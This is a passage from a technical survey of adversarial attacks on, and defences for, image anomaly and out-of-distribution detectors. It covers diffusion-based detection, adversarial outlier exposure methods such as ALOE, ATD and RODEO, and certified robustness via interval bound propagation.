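The two flows trained on features detect defects very well but are barely robust to attack. Attacking normal and defective items together makes the drop in AUROC look steeper, as it did for MSP on the vision transformer. Even so, an AUROC near zero means that for almost every pair of a normal and a defective item, the attacker can make the defective one look more normal.

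The APAE and PLS papers considered attacks on the reconstruction error, which is the detector's own score, so their claims rest on a more relevant test than InFlow's. RAE is "robust" in another sense, since it is designed to cope with noise and outliers in the training data. APAE, PLS and RAE all did so badly on MVTec AD without an attack that their results under attack are weak evidence of how they would do on data that suits them.

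### What diffusion adds

AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues' own detector, adds Gaussian noise to the test image, removes it in a single denoising step, and compares the result with the original at four resolutions. The score is the largest deviation from the usual reconstruction error of normal items. Because the diffusion model was trained only on normal items, it tends to replace a scratch with an intact surface, which leaves a large error where the scratch was. Cao and colleagues argue that the denoising step also removes the attacker's perturbation.

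Using the diffusion model as a filter in front of another detector worked much worse. With five diffusion steps before CFA, AUROC was 0.932 without an attack and 0.227 under attack. With 100 steps, the figures were 0.787 and 0.532. More steps remove more of the perturbation but also repair the defects that CFA is meant to detect. AdvRAD avoids this trade-off because it compares the repaired image with the original.

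A diffusion model doesn't guarantee robustness, though. AnoDDPM also measures reconstruction error, but it uses more structured noise, and its AUROC fell to 0.353 under attack. When Cao and colleagues gave it AdvRAD's scoring method, its AUROC fell further, to 0.231. The type of noise therefore seems to matter more than the formula for the error.

AdvRAD's result might also depend on its random noise, which makes the gradient vary between runs. Cao and colleagues tested this by averaging the attacker's gradient over 20 draws of the noise. On VisA, another collection of product photographs, the average AUROC fell from 0.813 under the ordinary attack to 0.739. This is still far above the other detectors they tested on VisA, which all scored below 0.01 under the ordinary attack. But AUROC fell to 0.462 on candles and 0.512 on cashews, two of the twelve products, so an attacker could defeat the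 detector on those.

Cao and colleagues' claim that the added noise should dominate the perturbation holds for each pixel, but not for the perturbation as a whole. With the usual noise schedule, AdvRAD's noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while the attacker changes each value by at most two. But changing all 196,608 values of the image by two levels produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 890 levels. The noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only about 43, so it doesn't hide the pattern. Any robustness has to come from the denoiser, which must remove the pattern as if it were noise.

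### From defects to unfamiliar images

AdvRAD's success may not carry over to OOD detection. The model can repair a specific defect, such as a scratch on an otherwise normal bottle, but an SVHN house number has no normal version. Even without an attack, a CIFAR-10 denoiser can reconstruct SVHN images with lower error than CIFAR-10 photographs, and so rank them as more normal.

A brief literature search found no end-to-end attack on a diffusion score using the standard OOD benchmarks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion denoising to make a classifier's OOD detection more robust, but does not address whether a diffusion model's own score resists attack.

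The closest evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images, and it is indirect because a generated image can show familiar objects. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that imperceptible perturbations reduced the accuracy of reconstruction-based detectors almost to zero. By contrast, *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reported that diffusion reconstruction makes such detectors more robust.

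Some diffusion scores seem more resistant to attack than others. CFS is close to a Mahalanobis distance on the diffusion model's features, so there is little reason to expect it to be more robust than the same distance on a classifier's features. DUO and EigenScore average over several noise levels and random changes, which could make them harder to attack, but averaging also smooths the score and gives the attacker a more reliable gradient.

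### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could train a diffusion model, a flow and a classifier on CIFAR-10 and attack all three with the same budgets. They would compute reconstruction error, DUO's sensitivity score and CFS from the diffusion model, and the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores from the classifier. The outliers would include CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each attack would target the score under test, and the researchers would report AUROC separately for attacks on ID images, on outliers and on both.

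The attack would have to account for random noise and any step without a useful gradient. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows how much adapting an attack can matter, though for a detector that isn't generative. On MVTec AD, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.977 without an attack to 0.762 under standard projected gradient descent and 0.671 under an attack adapted to the detector, both with a budget of 8/255. But on VisA the standard attack was slightly stronger, with an AUROC of 0.618 compared with 0.625 for the adapted attack, so a fair evaluation should use several attacks and take the lowest AUROC as the result.

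The researchers should also increase the number of attack steps until AUROC stops falling. If AUROC stays high even when the perturbation budget is large enough for the attacker to replace the whole image, the attack is failing for technical reasons, and the high AUROC is not evidence that the detector is robust.

Another comparison would separate the effect of denoising from that of random noise. The researchers could add the same noise to the classifier's inputs, train the classifier to handle it, and average its scores over the same number of draws. If the classifier then resists attack as well as the diffusion detector does, the diffusion model adds no robustness beyond what the noise provides. A clearly higher AUROC for the diffusion detector at every attack budget would support the idea that a model of the whole image is harder to fool.

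An attacker may also be free to choose the outlier instead of only making small perturbations to a given image. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searches a space of possible outliers for those that a detector is most likely to accept. Applying such a search to the same detectors would show whether the diffusion model scores whole regions of unfamiliar images as ID. A test limited to small changes around CIFAR-100 and SVHN images could miss these regions.

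## Attacks on exposure-trained detectors and adversarial training as a defence

Outlier exposure trains a network on examples it should reject, which might make it more resistant to attack than a detector that has seen only ID data. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked one detector of each kind on CIFAR-10. ODIN is a post-hoc score that softens the softmax with a high temperature and slightly changes each input to raise the network's confidence before scoring it. Lee and colleagues' classifier trains on outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN).

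Both detectors used a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The attack took 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) towards a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the share of attacked outliers that each detector accepted.

| Source of outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | GAN-trained, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | GAN-trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
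| PASCAL VOC | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers from every source, and the GAN-trained classifier caught 88.3% of the PASCAL VOC pictures. The attack therefore raised the share of VOC pictures that got past the GAN-trained classifier from 11.7% to about 47%.

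That is still far better than ODIN's 97%, but the attack probably didn't find the worst case. Doubling the budget hardly changed the result, and the share stayed well below 100% even with an unlimited budget. An attacker with no limit could replace the outlier with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search must have got stuck. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave it too little information. ODIN's 0% on noise is also misleading, because the same attack succeeded almost every time on a different network.

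### Why clean outliers leave their surroundings unprotected

The exposure loss depends only on the network's output at the auxiliary outliers. If the cat-dog classifier gives a picture of a chair equal logits for both animals, this loss is 0.69, its minimum, however quickly the gap between the logits changes when someone alters the picture.

An attacker can exploit a steep slope. Suppose the gap has an average absolute slope of only 0.05 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized picture, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 in the best direction for the attack then moves the gap by about 4.8. The classifier would classify the chair as a cat with 99.2% confidence, and the outlier loss on the altered picture would be 2.42.

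Adding more photographs or random noise to the training set is unlikely to fix this, because the network would almost never encounter the harmful pattern by chance. If every slope has the same size, a random pattern of changes with the same budget moves the gap by only about 0.09, since most of the changes cancel.

Chen and colleagues measured how attacks affect a DenseNet trained with plain outlier exposure on 80 Million Tiny Images. They attacked both the CIFAR-10 images and the outliers, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.251, and FPR@95 rose from 4.5% to almost 100%.

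### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version that an attack can find within the budget. Applied to both parts of the exposure loss, it gives

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} -\log q_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell_{\text{out}}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

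$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ for the loss on outliers. In the chair example, the loss is now 2.42, and the network has to flatten the slope to reduce it. Each training step first runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights on the resulting images. Ten attack steps add about ten forward and ten backward passes, so training takes several times as long.

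Four methods from 2019 to 2021 differ mainly in which images they attack and what they ask of the outliers.

| Method | Attacks ID images | Attacks outliers | Loss on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | no | yes | log of the highest class probability |
| ATOM | no | yes, after selecting informative ones | $-\log$ probability of an extra class |
| RATIO | yes | yes | cross-entropy with uniform probabilities |
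| ALOE | yes | yes | cross-entropy with uniform probabilities |

RATIO limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while ALOE limits the change to each pixel. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the two methods' objectives as otherwise identical.

Sehwag and colleagues had already tried training with an extra class and attacks on both ID images and outliers. They began with a network trained only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 images fairly well but attacks on outliers less well. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker could move 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images into a chosen wrong class, compared with 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of noise images.

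Adding 5,000 attacked ImageNet pictures to the training set reduced the attacker's success on ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. Using PASCAL VOC pictures instead reduced it to 15.8%, so some of the protection transferred from one set of everyday photographs to another. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by at most one percentage point when training used one outlier set, and by 3.1 points when it used four.

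The table compares ALOE, Chen and colleagues' method, with partial versions of it. The scores are AUROC without an attack and with a 1/255 attack on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 | 0.985 | 0.733 |
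| Plain exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 | 0.987 | 0.948 |
| Attacked ID images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

On both CIFAR datasets, attacking the ID images during training helps more than adding clean outliers does. Attacking the outliers as well adds another 0.129 on CIFAR-10 and 0.074 on CIFAR-100. Detection is much easier on traffic signs, where even plain outlier exposure still works under attack, possibly because the signs look very different from the test outliers.

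Despite its AUROC of 0.913, ALOE still makes many errors at a practical threshold. Under attack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, it accepted 54.0% of the outliers on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on CIFAR-100.

### Results at a larger budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255 on several kinds of detector, attacking each detector's own score. They used food photographs as training outliers and averaged AUROC over eight outlier sets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, birds, flowers and COIL-100, a collection of small objects photographed from many angles.

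In the table, HAT is adversarial training on ID images, designed to preserve more accuracy than the usual kind. OSAD training also attacks only ID images, and adds denoising layers and extra training tasks to encourage meaningful features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD. For each of HAT, OSAD and ALOE, the table uses whichever of four scores performed best when both ID and OOD images were attacked. For HAT and OSAD that was OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits using a distribution fitted to each class.

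| Detector, CIFAR-10 as ID data | Images attacked in training | Clean | ID attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | none | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on features | none | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATOM | outliers | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| OSAD | ID | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| HAT | ID | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
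| ALOE | both | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | both | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attacker perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, every detector except ATD does worse than chance. OpenGAN does better on features than on pixels, where its AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.000. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran OpenGAN in training mode, as its developers instructed, so each image's score depends on the rest of the batch. They note that this leaks information, so OpenGAN's figures may be too favourable.

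The weak result for ALOE is surprising, since HAT did better without seeing any outliers. The choice of training outliers may be responsible. Chen and colleagues used a huge, varied web collection, while the food photographs used here cover only a narrow part of what the test contains. The much larger training budget could also have hurt performance, because it makes the task harder to learn. ALOE's clean AUROC was 0.843 here and 0.983 in the original experiment.

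Training against attacks on both ID data and outliers also places conflicting demands on the detector's boundary. Suppose ID values lie below 1 and outliers above 2. If an attacker can move any value by up to 0.4, a threshold between 1.4 and 1.6 still separates the groups. If the attacker can move values by 0.6, no threshold can separate them. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking ID points in training widened the accepted region, while attacking outliers narrowed it. Photographs of different objects probably lie much farther apart than an attacker can move them, but a real network may not learn a boundary that uses all that space.

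At half the budget, 4/255, ATD reached an AUROC of 0.883 and HAT reached 0.633 when both ID and OOD inputs were attacked, while ALOE reached at most 0.422. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and the full budget, ATD reached 0.553, which is clearly better than the best earlier defence at 0.363 but barely better than guessing.

OSAD had looked robust in earlier tests because its developers attacked only the classifier's label, which can be changed without making an image look unfamiliar. On ID images, the label attack lowered OSAD's AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.813, while an attack on the detection score lowered it to 0.544. The gap was smaller for ATD, whose AUROC was 0.918 under the label attack and 0.837 under the score attack.

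### How ATD works

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) extends OpenGAN, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish ID features from outlier features and a generator supplies artificial outliers. Unlike OpenGAN, ATD takes the features from a classifier already trained with HAT and attacks the real images while training the discriminator.

Write $f(x)$ for the robust features, $D$ for the discriminator's probability that its input is ID, and $G(z)$ for a feature vector that the generator produces from random noise $z$. The objective is

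$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\log \min_\delta D(f(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_\delta D(f(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

where $\alpha = 0.5$ and every $\delta$ stays within the budget. The first term uses the version of an ID image that looks least familiar, and the second uses the version of a real outlier that looks most familiar. The third contains no attack because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator. It also keeps changing during training, which would give the discriminator an unstable target.

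Removing parts of ATD shows which ones matter. These figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Features from ordinary training | 0.706 | 0.029 |
| HAT features, no attacks on the discriminator in training | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| Images instead of features | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| Full method | 0.943 | 0.693 |

A detector that works on features clearly needs robust ones, because an adversarially trained discriminator can't make up for features that an attacker can change at will. Yet HAT features with a standard OOD score reach only 0.415 in the main table. Adding the discriminator, which is trained on both real and generated outliers, improves substantially on this. The version that works on images reached 0.546 when training also attacked the generated outliers, slightly less than without those attacks.

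Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested in several ways whether ATD only appeared robust. They attacked it with 100 steps, and most of its rivals with ten, and found that ATD's AUROC levelled off after about 50. AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in turn, lowered AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688. Perturbations made for other detectors never brought ATD's AUROC below 0.865. If these perturbations had worked better than direct attacks, that would have suggested that ATD's gradients were of little use to an attacker.

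ATD performs moderately worse on clean data, with an AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.995 for the vision transformer, although the transformer is much larger and was pretrained. ATD also uses outlier data, with food photographs for training and SVHN images for choosing which version of the discriminator to keep.

On Tiny ImageNet, ATD's AUROC was 0.883 without an attack and 0.635 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked at 4/255. The best of the other detectors reached 0.309 under the same attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues caution that larger datasets remain difficult, since even robust classification of known images is far from solved on them.

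### Which outliers to attack during training

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue in *RODEO* that the training outliers matter more under attack than without one. When they replaced the auxiliary outliers of ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, the methods became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images as outliers to CIFAR-10 under attack.

They support this with a theorem about three Gaussian distributions of equal spread. ID points centre on the origin, the test outliers on a point at distance $r$, and the training outliers on a point at distance $r'$, where $r' \geq r$. Let $\theta$ now be the angle between the directions of the two outlier centres. The best robust classifier for the training data puts its boundary halfway to the training outliers. If the attacker can move any point by a distance $\epsilon$, its error is

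$$\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{r'}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big] + \Big[1-\Phi\Big(r\cos\theta-\tfrac{r'}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the share of attacked ID points that the classifier rejects, and the second is the share of attacked test outliers that it accepts. The theorem states that their sum grows as the training outliers move farther away, if $\epsilon$ is small enough and the angle is suitable.

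Take test outliers at distance 4, training outliers in the same direction, and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Distance of training outliers | Boundary | ID rejected | Outliers accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.309 | 0.315 |

Moving the training outliers from distance 4 to 6 more than doubles the error, because the boundary moves too close to the test outliers. Nearer training outliers are better only up to a point. At distance 2 (the first row), which the theorem does not cover, they pull the boundary into the ID data and cause just as much error.

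The distance of the training outliers matters even without an attack. With $\epsilon = 0$, the sums are 0.046 for training outliers at distance 4 and 0.160 for those at distance 6. The attack increases these sums by 0.088 and 0.155 respectively, so more distant training outliers also make the classifier more vulnerable to the attack.

The direction of the training outliers also matters. If they are at distance 4 but 60 degrees away from the test outliers, the classifier accepts 69% of the attacked outliers. A second theorem in *RODEO* covers tightly concentrated outliers that could lie in any direction at a known distance. If the training outliers all come from a single direction, the worst-case average error is 50%, because the classifier accepts every outlier on the opposite side. Spreading them over the whole sphere reduces the error to zero. But this result depends on knowing the distance,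 and covering a sphere in hundreds of dimensions would take an enormous number of examples.

### RODEO's generated outliers

To get training outliers that are both varied and close to the ID data, RODEO edits the ID images themselves:

1. It finds words with a similar meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and discards those that are too similar. It also adds descriptions of damaged objects, such as "broken screw".
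2. It adds noise to an ID image, stopping at a random point between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. A pretrained diffusion model removes the noise while a version of CLIP, the network that matches images with text, steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
4. RODEO discards the image if CLIP still matches it too closely with the original class name.
5. A classifier with an extra class for outliers trains on attacked versions of the ID images and the generated ones. Its output for the extra class is the outlier score.

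Mirzaei and colleagues tested the classifier with up to 1,000 attack steps from ten random starting points and perturbed both ID images and outliers by up to 8/255. In the first two rows of the table, the outliers come from other datasets. In the other rows, 60% of a dataset's classes are ID and the remaining 40% are outliers.

| ID data (AUROC) | ATD, clean | ATD, attacked | RODEO, clean | RODEO, attacked |
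|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.691 | 0.932 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.548 | 0.881 | 0.647 |
| 60% of MNIST classes | 0.687 | 0.565 | 0.972 | 0.850 |
| 60% of CIFAR-10 classes | 0.490 | 0.324 | 0.796 | 0.627 |
| 60% of CIFAR-100 classes | 0.505 | 0.361 | 0.641 | 0.353 |

RODEO and ATD perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10 against other datasets. RODEO does clearly better on CIFAR-100 and on two of the three split datasets. ATD is close to chance on the split CIFAR datasets even without an attack, so poor detection in general partly explains its low robustness there. AutoAttack lowered RODEO's figures for the first two rows by less than 0.01 or not at all.

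The comparison with older methods is less reliable. *RODEO* reports AUROCs of 0.978 on clean data and 0.050 under attack for ALOE on CIFAR-10, and 0.827 and 0.244 for ATOM. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with low clean AUROC and more robustness for ALOE. One of the papers may have swapped the two rows, although different training settings could also explain the discrepancy.

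Mirzaei and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate the effect of the generated images from that of the rest of the method. They used a single class, or normal images of one kind, as the ID data and changed only the training outliers.

| ID data (AUROC under attack) | Noise | ImageNet pictures | Dream-OOD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.152 | 0.693 | 0.247 | 0.702 |
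| MNIST | 0.116 | 0.428 | 0.514 | 0.946 |
| Head CT scans | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.686 |
| Product photographs (MVTec AD) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.149 |

For CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet pictures worked almost as well as generated ones. Generated outliers help most with digits and medical scans, where everyday photographs differ too obviously from the ID data. The hospital in the earlier section on generated outliers had this problem, and starting from its own scans seems to help. However, the diffusion model and CLIP were trained on outside data, so, as with other pretrained generators, they may have seen the test outliers' classes.

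RODEO detects product defects poorly, with an AUROC on MVTec AD of 0.615 without an attack and 0.149 under an attack with a budget of 2/255. The diffusion detector AdvRAD, which repairs a defect and compares the result with the original, reached 0.811 at the same budget, though under a different attack. For small defects, comparing an image with a repaired version may be more effective than learning from artificial outliers.

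RODEO also gives up some performance on clean data. Averaged over eleven datasets in the single-class setting, its AUROC was 0.837 without an attack and 0.635 with one. Transformaly, which uses pretrained features and no adversarial training, had AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.037.

### Robust detection without auxiliary outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, question whether a robust detector needs outliers, arguing that exposure requires very large auxiliary datasets. Sehwag and colleagues' success with 5,000 images suggests that this isn't always true, but choosing suitable outliers remains a problem.

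SaGD attacks only ID images during training. It learns two representations of each image, one on a sphere and one in a hyperbolic space, whose geometry suits data with a tree-like structure. On the sphere, it uses CIDER's contrastive loss to keep each class compact. This should leave more empty space in which to detect outliers.

Adversarial training makes this harder because it tends to produce a "sharp" loss, one that rises steeply when the network's weights change a little. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

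$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \rho \rVert \leq r} L(\theta + \rho)$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the weights, $\rho$ is a change to them and $r$ limits its size. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SaGD adapts this procedure to the curved spaces. The attack used in training, Jitter, rescales the logits and adds random noise to its objective, which should help the defence generalise to other attacks.

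Li, Chang and Chen report an average FPR@95 that is lower than that of the best earlier defence by 14.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.7 points on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC is higher by 0.075 and 0.102, respectively. Each average combines results on clean images and under five attacks, so a larger improvement on clean images or against weak attacks can offset a smaller one against the strongest. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, so the lowest AUROC is more informative than the average.

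A defence could plausibly work without auxiliary outliers. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' comparison, HAT did better than ALOE when the only training outliers were pictures of food. To find out how much outliers add, researchers could train SaGD's network with and without attacked outliers from several sources, then attack its final score directly at 8/255.

### Should a detector accept manipulated ID images?

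The ranking of these defences depends on whether the evaluation includes attacks on ID images. On CIFAR-100, ATOM has a higher AUROC than ATD on clean data (0.925 against 0.877), and the two are almost level when the attacker perturbs only the outliers (0.728 against 0.739). When the attacker perturbs only the ID images, ATOM's AUROC falls to 0.089 and ATD's to 0.734. On CIFAR-10, ATD is much more robust than ATOM to both attacks.

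Chen and colleagues require detectors to resist attacks on ID images because a small perturbation doesn't change what an image shows. A car should still obey an altered stop sign, for example. Li, Chang and Chen also consider it an error to flag attacked ID images, since this produces unnecessary alarms.

Chen and colleagues also support this with an experiment. They attacked CIFAR-10 images to change the classifier's label, with a budget of 1/255, and the detectors rejected only 4–13% of them, close to the 5% of clean images that the threshold rejects by design. They conclude that such images are closer to ID data than to outliers. But the way those detectors behaved can't establish how a detector ought to behave. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, the Mahalanobis score did separate attacked ImageNet photographs from clean ones almost perfectly.

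The opposing view is that a detector may be right to reject a manipulated input. ACET and ATOM defend only against attacks on outliers, and the evaluations of InFlow and of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector treat flagging an attacked ID image as a success. No ordinary camera produces a pattern optimised against a particular network. If such a pattern makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit, asking a human or slowing down is safer than acting on the label.

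Rejection can itself do harm when an attacker can cause it at will. Sehwag and colleagues made a commercial content-moderation service classify 30 harmless images, including digits and noise, as objectionable. The attack needed about 3,000 queries per image on average and no access to the network's weights. A flood of such images would occupy the human moderators. The images in the attack were outliers, but an attacker who could force a detector to reject valid inputs could overload its human reviewers in the same way.

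Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of attack on ID images as one. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests of ATD, attacks on the detector's score left the label correct for 85% of images. Rejecting images attacked this way would usually discard a correct answer, which supports Chen and colleagues' requirement. Attacks on the label reduced accuracy to 62%, so rejection would often prevent a mistake. ATD's AUROC stayed high under these attacks because the detector still scored most of the images as ID. A detector that accepts attacked ID images therefore relies on the classifier to label them correctly.

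AUROC does not capture this difference because it does not measure whether the predicted label is right. Researchers could instead report how often the whole system accepts an attacked ID image with the right label, accepts it with the wrong label, or rejects it. They could also report how many of the rejected images had the right label. The tests should include an attack designed to get an image accepted with a wrong label, because that outcome is the most dangerous for the car. An evaluation for a moderation service could give more weight to needless rejections, while one for a car could give more weight to accepted images with wrong labels.

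## Detectors with proven robustness bounds

An attack experiment can prove that a detector is weak, but it cannot prove that one is strong, because a better attack may still succeed. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein demonstrated this problem in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) by breaking ACET and ATOM, two published defences that train on attacked outliers.

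The ATOM paper reported near-perfect AUROCs under attack for both ATOM and ACET, using models trained to withstand a budget of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the same models with a budget of only 0.01, about 2.5/255, and perturbed only the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.144. With the datasets swapped, both defences fell to 0.002. Only the ACET model for CIFAR-10 held up, with an AUROC of 0.805.

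The older attacks probably got stuck because these defences make the network's output almost flat around outliers. Meinke and colleagues started one of their attacks from seven different points, including a lower-contrast version of the image. They also added a gradient-free attack that makes 5,000 queries, and kept the worst result for each image.

A certificate works from the other side. If $h(x)$ is the detector's confidence that $x$ belongs to a known class, an attack finds a value $\underline{h}$ that the attacker can reach, and a certificate proves a value $\overline{h}$ that nobody can exceed:

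$$\underline{h}(x) \;\leq\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} h(x') \;\leq\; \overline{h}(x)$$

Using $\underline{h}$ for every outlier gives the attacked AUROC, and using $\overline{h}$ gives the guaranteed AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two. If the attacked AUROC is 0.54 and the guaranteed AUROC is 0.53, a stronger attack within the budget can lower the AUROC by at most another 0.01.

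### Confidence far from the data

Classifiers can also be overconfident without an attacker. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative activations with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where every logit changes at a constant rate.

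Meinke and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 as inputs move farther away in almost any direction. For example, suppose the "cat" logit rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the "dog" logit by 0.1. At a distance of 10, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At 50, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. When Meinke and colleagues moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions, even networks that had low confidence on the original images became fully confident, including those trained with outlier exposure.

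CCU (Meinke and Hein, 2020) prevents this by adding explicit density estimates to the classifier. It fits one Gaussian mixture to the ID data and another to auxiliary outliers, and puts the two densities into the formula for the ideal exposed classifier, weighting ID data and outliers equally.

The wider Gaussians dominate far from the data. Suppose the ID density is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the outlier density has the same centre and a standard deviation of 3, and there are ten classes. Even if the network is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 0.78 at the centre, 0.40 at a distance of 2 and 0.10 at a distance of 4.

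Gaussian mixtures are too crude to describe photographs, so CCU offers no useful guarantee close to the ID data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that CCU's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN fell from 0.971 to 0.148 under an attack with a budget of 0.01. For images, this weakness matters more than failures far from the data, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can be arbitrarily far away.

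### Interval bound propagation

To prove something about every image within a pixel budget, interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates an interval for each neuron. Let $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ be the lower and upper ends of the inputs to a layer. Split its weights $W$ into the positive ones, $W_+$, and the negative ones, $W_-$. A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, so it takes the opposite end of the interval:

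$$\overline{h} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b), \qquad \underline{h} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b)$$

The table follows two pixels with a budget of 0.1 through a small layer with two neurons and then to a single output.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value without attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | – | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
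| Pixel $x_2$ | – | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | $\operatorname{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Output $g$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.1 |

The upper bound for $h_1$ is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and the upper bound for $g$ is 1.1 − 2 × 0 = 1.1, so no attack within the budget can push the output above 1.1.

The bound is valid but loose. Within these intervals, $g$ simplifies to $x_2$, so its true maximum is 0.5. IBP combines the largest $h_1$, which requires pixels of 0.7 and 0.3, with the smallest $h_2$, which requires both pixels to be 0.5. No single image meets both conditions. This error builds up from layer to layer, so the bounds on a deep network can become too wide to be useful. Training can keep them narrower, because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights.

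### GOOD and its cost

GOOD, the method proposed in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trains a classifier to have low IBP bounds around auxiliary outliers. For each pair of classes, it calculates an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ within the budget. The confidence then satisfies

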